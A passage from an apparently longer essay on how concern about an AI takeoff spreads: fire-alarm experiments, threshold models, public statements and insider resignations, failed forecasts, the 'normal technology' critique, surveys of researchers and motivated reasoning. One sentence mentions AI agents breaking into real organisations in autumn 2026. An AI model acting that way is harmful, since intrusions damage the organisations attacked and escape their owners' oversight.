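Her first argument is that real fire alarms often fail to move people. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a fire alarm, people who sat with calm actors still stayed. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave before finishing or paying for their meals. This case is uncertain because the alarm may have come too late to save them. Kinateder and Warren's experiment is better evidence for her. Both people in the room could plainly hear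 the alarm, and each could see that the other heard it, but only 3 of 25 participants left when their companion did not.

Grace suggests that when alarms work, they also help in other ways, by giving cautious people a reason to cite other than their own fear, an excuse to leave, or an instruction from someone in authority. These effects can be weaker or stronger, so a respected scientist's warning or a worrying test result could make it a little easier to speak up about AI.

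Grace therefore expects concern to rise as it has for other dangers, through accumulating evidence, discussion, and people who warn early and put up with the embarrassment. Her examples include climate change, the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. People came to take these seriously without a single moment when worry became acceptable. She admits that this process is not obviously adequate for AI, but she does not think it hopeless.

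### What Covid adds

One reader objected that Grace had only shown fire alarms to be rare, which Yudkowsky could readily accept. If societies have no way to create common knowledge of most dangers, that may be why they handle them badly. The reader thought the response to Covid-19 was the most obvious example, and saw little evidence that people coordinate effectively before a disaster rather than after it.

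Covid gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. The World Health Organization sounded its official alarm on 30 January 2020 by declaring an international emergency, but most Western governments imposed few restrictions at home until March. The alarm did not produce action, which is what Grace would expect. But the gradual process she relies on also took weeks, while infections were doubling every few days. Governments then closed schools and businesses in quick succession, after Italy's hospitals ran short of beds and other countries began to act.

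Recombinant DNA research is a better example of people coordinating before harm occurs. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, although the technique had harmed nobody. Scientists generally complied until a conference the following year, where participants agreed on precautions. The field was small, the signatories did such research themselves, and they lost little by waiting briefly. AI development involves far more people and money.

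Grace is probably right that people can become more cautious without an alarm, and Yudkowsky is probably right that they lose time waiting for each other. How much the delay matters depends on how soon the danger arrives. If concern takes ten years to build, it will come in time for a takeoff thirty years away, but not for one that begins in two.

### How one person can change a crowd

Grace's account depends on early speakers making it easier for others to follow. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how this can happen. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join,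 and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first person still starts rioting, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer might conclude that the first crowd was violent and the second peaceful, although the two consist of almost the same people.

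The second crowd is also very close to a riot. If one more person willing to riot alone turned up, there would be two rioters. Both people with threshold 2 would then join, making four, which is enough for the people with thresholds 3 and 4, and soon everyone would be rioting.

Researchers deciding whether to sign a letter, or employees deciding whether to object to a project, may be in a similar position. If few speak up, the others could be indifferent or waiting for one more person to do so, so their silence is poor evidence of what they think. In the fire-alarm experiment, when one person walked out, the share of participants who left rose from 68% to 92%.

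However, Granovetter's model cannot show whether the crowd is right. A false alarm about AI could spread the same way as a justified one, and so could confidence that there is nothing to worry about. The model explains why sudden changes in what people say are hard to predict, but because thresholds are hard to measure beforehand, it cannot be used to predict when such a change will happen.

### When everyone knows and nobody acts

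Even common knowledge of a danger may not be enough. The Psychologist describes an online game in which more than 2,000 people, in groups of two or five, imagined renting market stalls and earning $1 a day. Sometimes the market's manager needed help from one of them. Whoever helped lost half of that day's earnings, but if nobody helped, the manager fined everyone $1. The researchers varied what each player knew about what the others knew. In one version, the manager announced the request by loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge.

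Some simple game theory shows why the loudspeaker might not solve the problem. Suppose that there are *n* players, that each wants only to keep as much money as possible, and that they cannot agree on who should help. Let *q* be the chance that any one of them refuses. Helping costs 50 cents for certain, while refusing costs $1 if all the others refuse too. If players are to be undecided between the two, the chance that all the others refuse must be one half:

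*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = ½.

With two players, each has a 50% chance of not helping, so nobody helps 25% of the time. With five, each player's chance of not helping rises to about 84%, and nobody helps 42% of the time. The real players also helped less in the larger groups when the request was common knowledge.

Slowing AI development is harder than helping the market manager or leaving a burning building. Each person who leaves a burning building is safer whatever the others do, but a company that slows down on its own bears the cost, and the danger may remain because its rivals continue.

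### Whether people misjudge each other's views on AI

The smoke experiment can explain the quiet about AI only if people are wrong about what others think. There is little direct evidence that they are. In a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, experts in AI research and policy estimated how likely digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience) were and guessed their group's median answer. They guessed 32%, but the median was 50%, so they underestimated how seriously the other respondents took the idea.

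The survey was about machine consciousness, though, and someone can expect conscious machines without expecting a takeoff. People who take digital minds seriously may also have been more willing to respond. If so, 32% might have been a good guess for experts in general, and wrong only for those who replied.

People can badly misjudge what others think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported several major climate policies, but that Americans estimated this support at only 37% to 43%. Americans may also misjudge one another's views on AI, though the error could be much larger or smaller.

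A person who expects superintelligence within a few years and thinks most experts disagree is probably right about the experts. The median expert in the 2026 panel put AGI, a lesser achievement, at 2050. Such a person may keep quiet because they belong to a real minority, and learning everyone's true opinion would not embolden them. Concern about AI is much more common than this expectation, so someone who hides their concern because they think they are alone is more likely to be mistaken.

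### Public statements

If people are waiting for each other, a public statement with many signatures could show them that they are not alone. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tried this in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wrote that they wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously.

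The statement probably did make the subject more respectable. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament. A politician who raised the risk of extinction could now cite the people building the technology. But the statement was easy to sign, since it gave no date and proposed no specific measures, and the companies whose heads signed it kept developing more powerful AI. Onlookers who see an executive warn of extinction and then release the next model may doubt that the danger is pressing, much as people may doubt there is a fire when the actors around them glance at the smoke and return to a questionnaire.

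The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asked for much more. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden, which made it harder to dismiss the demand as partisan. The heads of the leading AI companies, who could have stopped the work themselves as Berg and his colleagues could, did not sign.

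Another statement, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. These statements fit Grace's view that people gradually become more willing to speak, and the call for a ban went much further than the one-sentence statement of 2023. An effect on the public is harder to find, since Pew found the same level of concern in June 2026 as in 2023. The call for a ban did not stop the companies either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a year later. Repeated statements could even become less effective if everyone learns from them only that nothing happens afterwards.

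### Resignations and warnings from inside

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, so it is better evidence that someone means what they say. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise. This change probably lowered other people's thresholds, in Granovetter's terms, because they risked less by speaking out.

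Some employees still feared the consequences of speaking out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Several signed anonymously. Colleagues who see an anonymous signature learn that someone shares their worry, but also that this person thought it unsafe to give a name.

In autumn 2026, more laboratory staff resigned or warned publicly about where AI was heading, and in November Alexandr Wang published his essay while still running Meta's AI work. Such warnings are worth attention because insiders may know about models and results that the public has not seen, particularly if Yudkowsky is right that outsiders learn of an advance late. But confidentiality often prevents insiders from sharing the evidence, and sincere people can misjudge it. The public also hears much more from those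 who leave than from the many who stay, some of whom have seen the same results and are less worried.

A resignation can also make objections inside the company less likely. If the person with threshold 0 leaves Granovetter's crowd before acting, the other 99 never start. But if that person leaves in open protest and colleagues count this as the first act, others may follow.

The clearest result of these warnings so far is that OpenAI changed its agreements with former staff, which made it easier for them to speak but did not slow AI development. Any wider effect of the autumn 2026 warnings is hard to isolate, because AI agents had broken into real organisations shortly before, giving people a separate reason for alarm.

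## Failed predictions and the reasoned case for doubt

When people warned about AI in autumn 2026, the public had been hearing confident predictions about it since the 1950s. Many of the early predictions gave dates, which passed without the predictions coming true. Anyone who remembers this can doubt new predictions without being biased, and some critics have better reasons for doubt.

### Seventy years of early dates

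Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, knew the field as well as anyone when they made predictions that proved too optimistic. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work a man can do". In 1967 Minsky expected most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be solved within a generation.

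The people funding AI research eventually lost patience. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. Britain then stopped funding AI at all but a few universities, and the American military's research agency cut back too. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. Much of it disappeared when the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

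In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked whether AI forecasts in general were any better than the famous failures. Over a third of the 95 predictions they studied put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasts that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed, and experts chose much the same dates as other people. A date about twenty years away is near enough to interest an audience and far enough off that few people will hold the forecaster to it.

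AI researchers' predicted dates for machines outperforming people have recently moved earlier, whereas a forecast that was always twenty years away would move a year later every year. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest of AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who publish at leading conferences. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By December 2024 the date was 2042, still 18 years away and well inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala had learned to distrust. Researchers gave a much later date (2098) when asked about every occupation instead of every task, a gap that also appeared in the 2016 survey Yudkowsky cited.

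### The association with science fiction

Many people first encountered superintelligence in films and novels, and some of those who developed the idea also worked on the fiction. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew, and Vinge put the singularity into his novels.

After two AI winters, researchers had good reason to avoid the subject of general AI. Many stopped calling their work "artificial intelligence" and called it machine learning or knowledge-based systems instead. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has recalled that anyone who talked about general AI in those years risked being taken for a crank. As late as 2015, Andrew Ng, then head of research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A young researcher who brought up general AI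 could lose standing and had little chance of publishing work on it.

The silence of experts was therefore weaker evidence against a takeoff than it seemed. Some had considered the idea and rejected it, while others had never considered it because they had something to lose by doing so. But ignoring it was also sensible for a long time, because early systems could play chess or recognise images but could not contribute meaningfully to their own development, as TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) points out.

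The stigma has faded but not disappeared. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, told TimesLIVE that the scenario "sounds a little bit like science fiction", then called it "frighteningly real". Novelists choose stories for their drama, so their influence is a reason to distrust vivid details, such as a machine that hates its makers, but it isn't evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research.

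### What a false alarm should do to belief

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a takeoff is near, and that experts would warn of one in 90% of the cases where it was near and 30% of the cases where it was not. Out of 1,000 such cases, a takeoff would be near in 50, and experts would warn in 45 of them. They would also warn in 285 of the other 950. Of their 330 warnings, 45 would be right, so the chance that a warning is true is about 14%.

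In this example, 86% of warnings are false alarms, but each warning still nearly triples the probability that a takeoff is near. Silence lowers that probability from 5% to 0.7%, because a takeoff is near in only five of the 670 cases where experts stay silent.

A history of false alarms should make us lower the 30% estimate. If experts would warn in 60% of the cases where nothing was coming, a warning raises the chance only to about 7%. If they would warn in 90% of cases whether or not something was coming, the chance stays at 5%. Warnings from people who warn constantly are therefore evidence of neither danger nor safety. Failed forecasts can also give us reason to lower the initial 5%, because we learn about the problem from them. Simon's error, for example, showed that human abilities were much harder to reproduce than he had thought.

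The number of people giving a warning matters only if they reached their views separately. In terms of odds,

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if true ÷ chance of a warning if false).

Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 (5%) by 3 gives 3 to 19, which is the 14% above. Three independent warnings would multiply the original odds by 27 and raise the chance to 59%. If the same essay had persuaded all three experts, their warnings would count as roughly one, and the chance would stay near 14%.

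### Whether people stop listening

People might ignore warnings more than this arithmetic justifies. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments published in 1984, Shlomo Breznitz told participants to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is mostly about weather warnings, and it is mixed. A 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in places with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the Carolinas in 1996, they found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether people left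 for the next storm.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect in 2015 with a game in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt when no frost came. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and so did very low ones, presumably because advice that avoids nearly all false alarms also misses some frosts. Moderately fewer false alarms made no significant difference. Participants who were told the probability of frost followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

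Weather offices issue many warnings, and everyone soon learns whether each was right. Warnings about a takeoff may go unresolved for decades, and they come from different people, so the cry-wolf effect could be weaker for AI, or it could lead people to distrust the whole subject instead of one forecaster. The finding about probabilities is easier to apply. TimesLIVE reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If the chance were exactly 10%, there would be a 90% chance of this not happening, so an uneventful decade would not make the warning a false alarm, though it would also do little to show that Hubinger had been right.

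### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Experts have also given reassurances that failed. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon thought of a way to get such power. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, those could strike two more atoms, and the reaction would grow by itself. Szilard had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about a war with atomic bombs, and he took the prospect seriously enough to patent the idea and have the British Admiralty keep the patent secret.

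Rutherford's doubt that atoms could be a source of power was reasonable in 1933. Experimenters were putting far more energy into atoms than they got out. Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years on the wrong ones. Chemists in Berlin did not discover that neutrons could split uranium until the end of 1938.

Early in 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work on uranium secret, and his colleague Isidor Rabi took the request to Fermi, the doubter in Yudkowsky's example. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

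Fermi's estimate of 10% could have been right even though the chain reaction worked, since things with a 10% chance do happen. His mistake was to treat 10% as zero when deciding about precautions. Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and preparing for it. Two people who give an AI takeoff the same chance can likewise disagree about whether to prepare for it.

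### The cases people remember

People retell the story of Rutherford because his doubts proved wrong, but nobody celebrates the engineers who doubted a manufacturer's 1955 promise of nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within ten years. If experts dismissed 100 predicted breakthroughs and were wrong about five, people would tell stories only about those five, even though the experts were right about the other 95. The stories doubters tell are selected too, since Simon's forecast is famous because it failed. History also cannot include a case in which doubters were wrong about human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

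One failed forecast resembles the argument for an AI takeoff more closely than any of these. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that world population had been growing faster than exponentially. More people produced more technology, which supported more people. If the pattern continued, their formula gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date chosen partly as a joke, although the mathematics was serious. The curve fitted the past very well, and the feedback behind it was real. But population growth began to slow within about a decade because people chose to have fewer children, and when the day came a little over 8 billion people were alive. The case shows that a self-reinforcing process can run for centuries and then stop for a reason that is not in the equation, though it proves nothing about AI.

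### AI as normal technology

The best-known current case for doubt is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their case does not require AI to stop improving. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

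Their argument is about the gap between what AI can do and what it changes, which they divide into four stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users make simple apps with it, and finally society reorganises around it, perhaps with software made for each person. Each stage has its own limit on speed. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because, even with better motors, owners had to redesign buildings and work that had been arranged around a central steam engine.

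Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think AI cannot remove the main limits on its power through recursive self-improvement, because those limits lie outside AI systems. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost, and better software alone will not change the institutions responsible. They also give evidence that people adopt AI more slowly than headlines suggest. Nearly a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%. Both figures are old by AI standards, but they show how far use can lag behind access.

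Narayanan wrote a note replying to those who saw an explosion in Anthropic's chart of how much AI research Claude leads. He distinguished delegating a task from automating it, automating tasks from automating a whole process, and all of these from faster progress. His precedent is programming, where AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, release software only moderately faster, and have brought users no clear benefit. He expects people to remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. He also cites the long-standing puzzle that individual researchers produce more while science as a whole advances more slowly by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and gets similar ideas.

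Other critics focus on research itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI helps to improve AI but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. AI companies test ideas by running experiments on scarce, expensive chips. If AI proposes a hundred times as many ideas but the number of chips stays the same, most ideas must wait to be tested, and the only gain comes from choosing better ones. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each further step in AI has taken more resources than the last and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

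Some of this case has weakened. In September, Naam argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's study of Anthropic has since found an acceleration, and Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives another reason to expect fast progress. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence in solving many small problems, and AI quickly went from weak to formidable at mathematics.

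A larger difficulty is that slow adoption protects the rest of the economy more than it slows AI research. An AI company does not have to persuade hospitals or air traffic controllers before using its own model to build the next one. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a May 2026 newsletter post that attackers needn't wait either. If a takeoff can happen inside a few companies, most of the barriers they describe would delay its effects but not the takeoff itself. They answer that AI research faces more fundamental problems than its enthusiasts realise, and that greater capability would not by itself give an AI power over the world. But they grant in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

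So far the economy looks as they would expect. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay but asks what would follow if it were wrong, noted that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end. A takeoff could begin before employment or wages changed, so they are better evidence about AI's effect on work than about its effect on AI research.

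### LeCun and the missing breakthrough

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, makes a different objection. He thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become, because they learn from text, which describes the world in little detail. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large model has from nearly all public writing. To reach that level, he thinks a machine needs an internal model of how the world behaves and the ability to plan with it.

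LeCun has also argued that long answers go wrong because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that models can't correct their errors, which is doubtful because they can notice mistakes and go back. If they couldn't, the best models would hardly ever complete several-hour tasks, which they now usually do.

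His broader view has had wide support. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Still, doubters have made failed predictions too. In 2022 LeCun said that no language model would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and models were soon answering such questions. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that Pinker, a psychologist, has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much cleverer than it already was, and that each new model has proved him wrong. Alexander is a partisan in this debate, and he answers only part of Pinker's case. Pinker also argues that any intelligence must learn about the world by observation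 and experiment, which take time.

A takeoff could still happen even if LeCun is right about language models. Someone would have to invent whatever is missing, and language models might help. His objection rules out recursive self-improvement only if language models are also too limited to find the method that would replace them.

### What AI researchers said in October 2026

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of these researchers, 26.2% said recursive self-improvement already exists, another 21.4% expected it within two years, and only 2.9% said it would never happen. On AGI, 22.3% said it exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Yet 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA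 menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% said the same of superintelligence.

Two-thirds of the respondents (66%) thought AGI already existed or would within five years, and 52.4% said that it needed a breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have held both views, so people can believe that something fundamental is missing and still expect AGI soon.

The survey is too small to settle much. The 26.2% who said recursive self-improvement exists were 27 people. Even in a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 8.5 points, and nothing indicates that the sample was random. Respondents had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including papers without peer review, and only 21.4% were from North America, where most of the leading laboratories are. The answers also depend on what respondents took recursive self-improvement to mean, which is disputed.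 Someone impressed by AI that writes its makers' code might say it exists, while someone who stressed the survey's condition of little human intervention would say it does not.

AI Impacts' survey is much larger and analysed answers from 1,580 researchers. But only 10% of those invited replied, the answers were over 18 months old when they were published, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented. In the previous round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously but did not expect one. When asked whether AI that did nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median answer was "even chance". The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession two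 years after it could do every task.

Survey wording affects how alarmed AI researchers seem. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused to take part in the previous round because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. Only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* had existential concerns, although more worried about controlling advanced AI.

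### Explaining belief instead of doubt

Psychology can explain why people believe in a takeoff as easily as why they doubt it. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that predictions of superintelligence share a pattern with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the present order is corrupt or limited, a transformation is close, and those who come through it will leave their mortal bodies behind. The choice Good described in 1959 between Utopia and the extermination of the human race fits this pattern. So does Sam Altman's remark, in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), that "We are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had waited for this all his life.

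People can also adopt beliefs from those around them. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that many people in AI safety and the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities now believe that self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world are all imminent. They may agree because they have studied the same evidence, or because they would lose friends and standing if they doubted any of these claims. If social pressure explains their agreement, their many warnings should count as only a few. Williams still thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans, because they include well-informed people and some with impressive forecasting records.

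Companies may profit from belief as well. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Fortune that businesses have made big investments that have to pay off, and that calling a product dangerously powerful is a way to attract attention. On the other side, the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) says that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Both suspicions may be accurate, but neither shows how much AI speeds up research. Someone who uses such explanations only against opponents is not using them to find out what is true.

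### Telling doubt from resistance

A person's reasons can still be tested, most usefully by asking in advance what would change their mind. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator unrelated to the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, expects recursive self-improvement within a year but gives human extinction by 2050 a probability of "literally zero". In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the host asks whether an incident far more shocking than any so far could change his mind. Prakash answers that he already expects much crazier events and completely rules out the death of all humans. No evidence could change his estimate, because in the odds formula above a starting value of zero stays zero whatever multiplies it. Evidence also couldn't change the mind of a believer who is certain of a takeoff.

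Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that this prediction has already failed or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their views. That is consistent with their thesis, which is about how slowly AI changes society, so evidence against it would have to come from AI's effects on society. But they decline to describe the world of 2035, which makes their views harder to check.

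Another sign of reasoned doubt is that doubters say exactly which claim they doubt and what information is missing. In May 2026 Google said that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code, and that nobody could verify the claim without the prompt, the code and the logs. They also credited Google with disclosing the cost and accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could work for very long periods on some tasks. These concessions suggest that they were not simply resisting an unwelcome conclusion.

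The two sides could also agree on a test in advance. Narayanan predicts that the pace of progress will not change suddenly as the share of research led by AI approaches 100%. If that share reaches 90% and progress is no faster for the same number of chips, people who expect a takeoff should become much less confident. If progress is several times faster, Narayanan should become much less confident in his prediction.

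## How interests and unwelcome consequences shape belief

A test agreed in advance settles a dispute only if both sides accept the result, and people tend to hold results they dislike to a higher standard. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence partly by whether its conclusion is welcome. Many people have reason to dislike the idea of a takeoff. They could lose income or standing, it might require policies they oppose, and the thought of it can be frightening.

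### A higher standard for unwelcome evidence

People who reason this way still need reasons for what they believe. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, they ask whether they can believe a welcome conclusion, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Most claims have some evidence behind them and most studies have some flaw, so people can usually find a reason to accept a conclusion they like or reject one they don't.

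Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people can be slower to accept unwelcome news, using a fake medical test. Students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to find out whether they had an enzyme deficiency. The paper was ordinary and never changed colour. The researchers had told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Students who got the bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished, and more of them tested themselves again.

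Even a modest double standard can have a large effect. Suppose someone reads ten equally good studies, five suggesting that a takeoff is near and five suggesting that it is not, and each study they accept doubles or halves their odds that a takeoff is near. A fair reader ends up where they started. A reader who dislikes the idea of a takeoff might accept four of the five reassuring studies but only two of the five alarming ones, which would move them from even odds to 4 to 1 against a near takeoff. This reader's criticisms may all be correct, since the rejected studies may all have had real flaws.

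In an experiment reported in *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, participants interpreted a study's numerical results and then learned the correct interpretation. Both liberals and conservatives tended to reject that interpretation when it conflicted with their attitudes.

Interests can also favour belief. An investor in an AI company may readily believe that AI will soon do most research but struggle to believe that it could escape human control. A researcher who has spent twenty years warning about superintelligence would not welcome evidence that superintelligence is impossible.

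### Solution aversion

People may also deny a problem because they dislike what others want to do about it. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this idea in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. In the main experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy to address the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, only 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

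In another experiment, the problem was violent home break-ins and the proposed remedy was either looser or tighter gun control. This time, people with more liberal views on guns were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened.

The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If 30 Republicans had read about each climate policy, the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 23 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Republicans may also have taken the mention of a carbon tax as a sign that the statement came from their political opponents, whom they trusted less. They would then have doubted the claim because of its apparent source rather than its consequences.

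The best-known remedies for the dangers of self-improving AI, including strict regulation, a pause or ban, and agreements with China, are likely to put off several groups. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (Cervantes, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the public half of the largest American AI companies. If Campbell and Kay are right, someone who distrusts government would find a takeoff easier to believe in if the proposed remedy were private insurance or prizes for safety research. An AI engineer might find it easier to believe in if nobody were proposing to stop the engineer's work.

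Nobody seems to have tested this by attaching different remedies to the same forecast about AI. The closest research is on how to word warnings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction fails to mobilise people partly because they avoid thinking about death. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction. But people could instead respond weakly to messages about extinction because they think it is unlikely.

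### Jobs and human standing

Turing expected people who valued thinking highly to resist the idea of thinking machines. Attachment to work may cause as much resistance, because many people get more from their work than money. In a 1955 survey by Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss, 80% of employed American men said they would keep working even if they inherited enough to live on comfortably.

Most people can still see a threat to their own work, though. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Truck drivers have more reason than most people to dismiss self-driving trucks, but Ron Theusch, a driver in Minnesota, told a reporter that he could picture them running up and down the motorway all day, and that losing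 jobs, including his own, was his main worry about AI.

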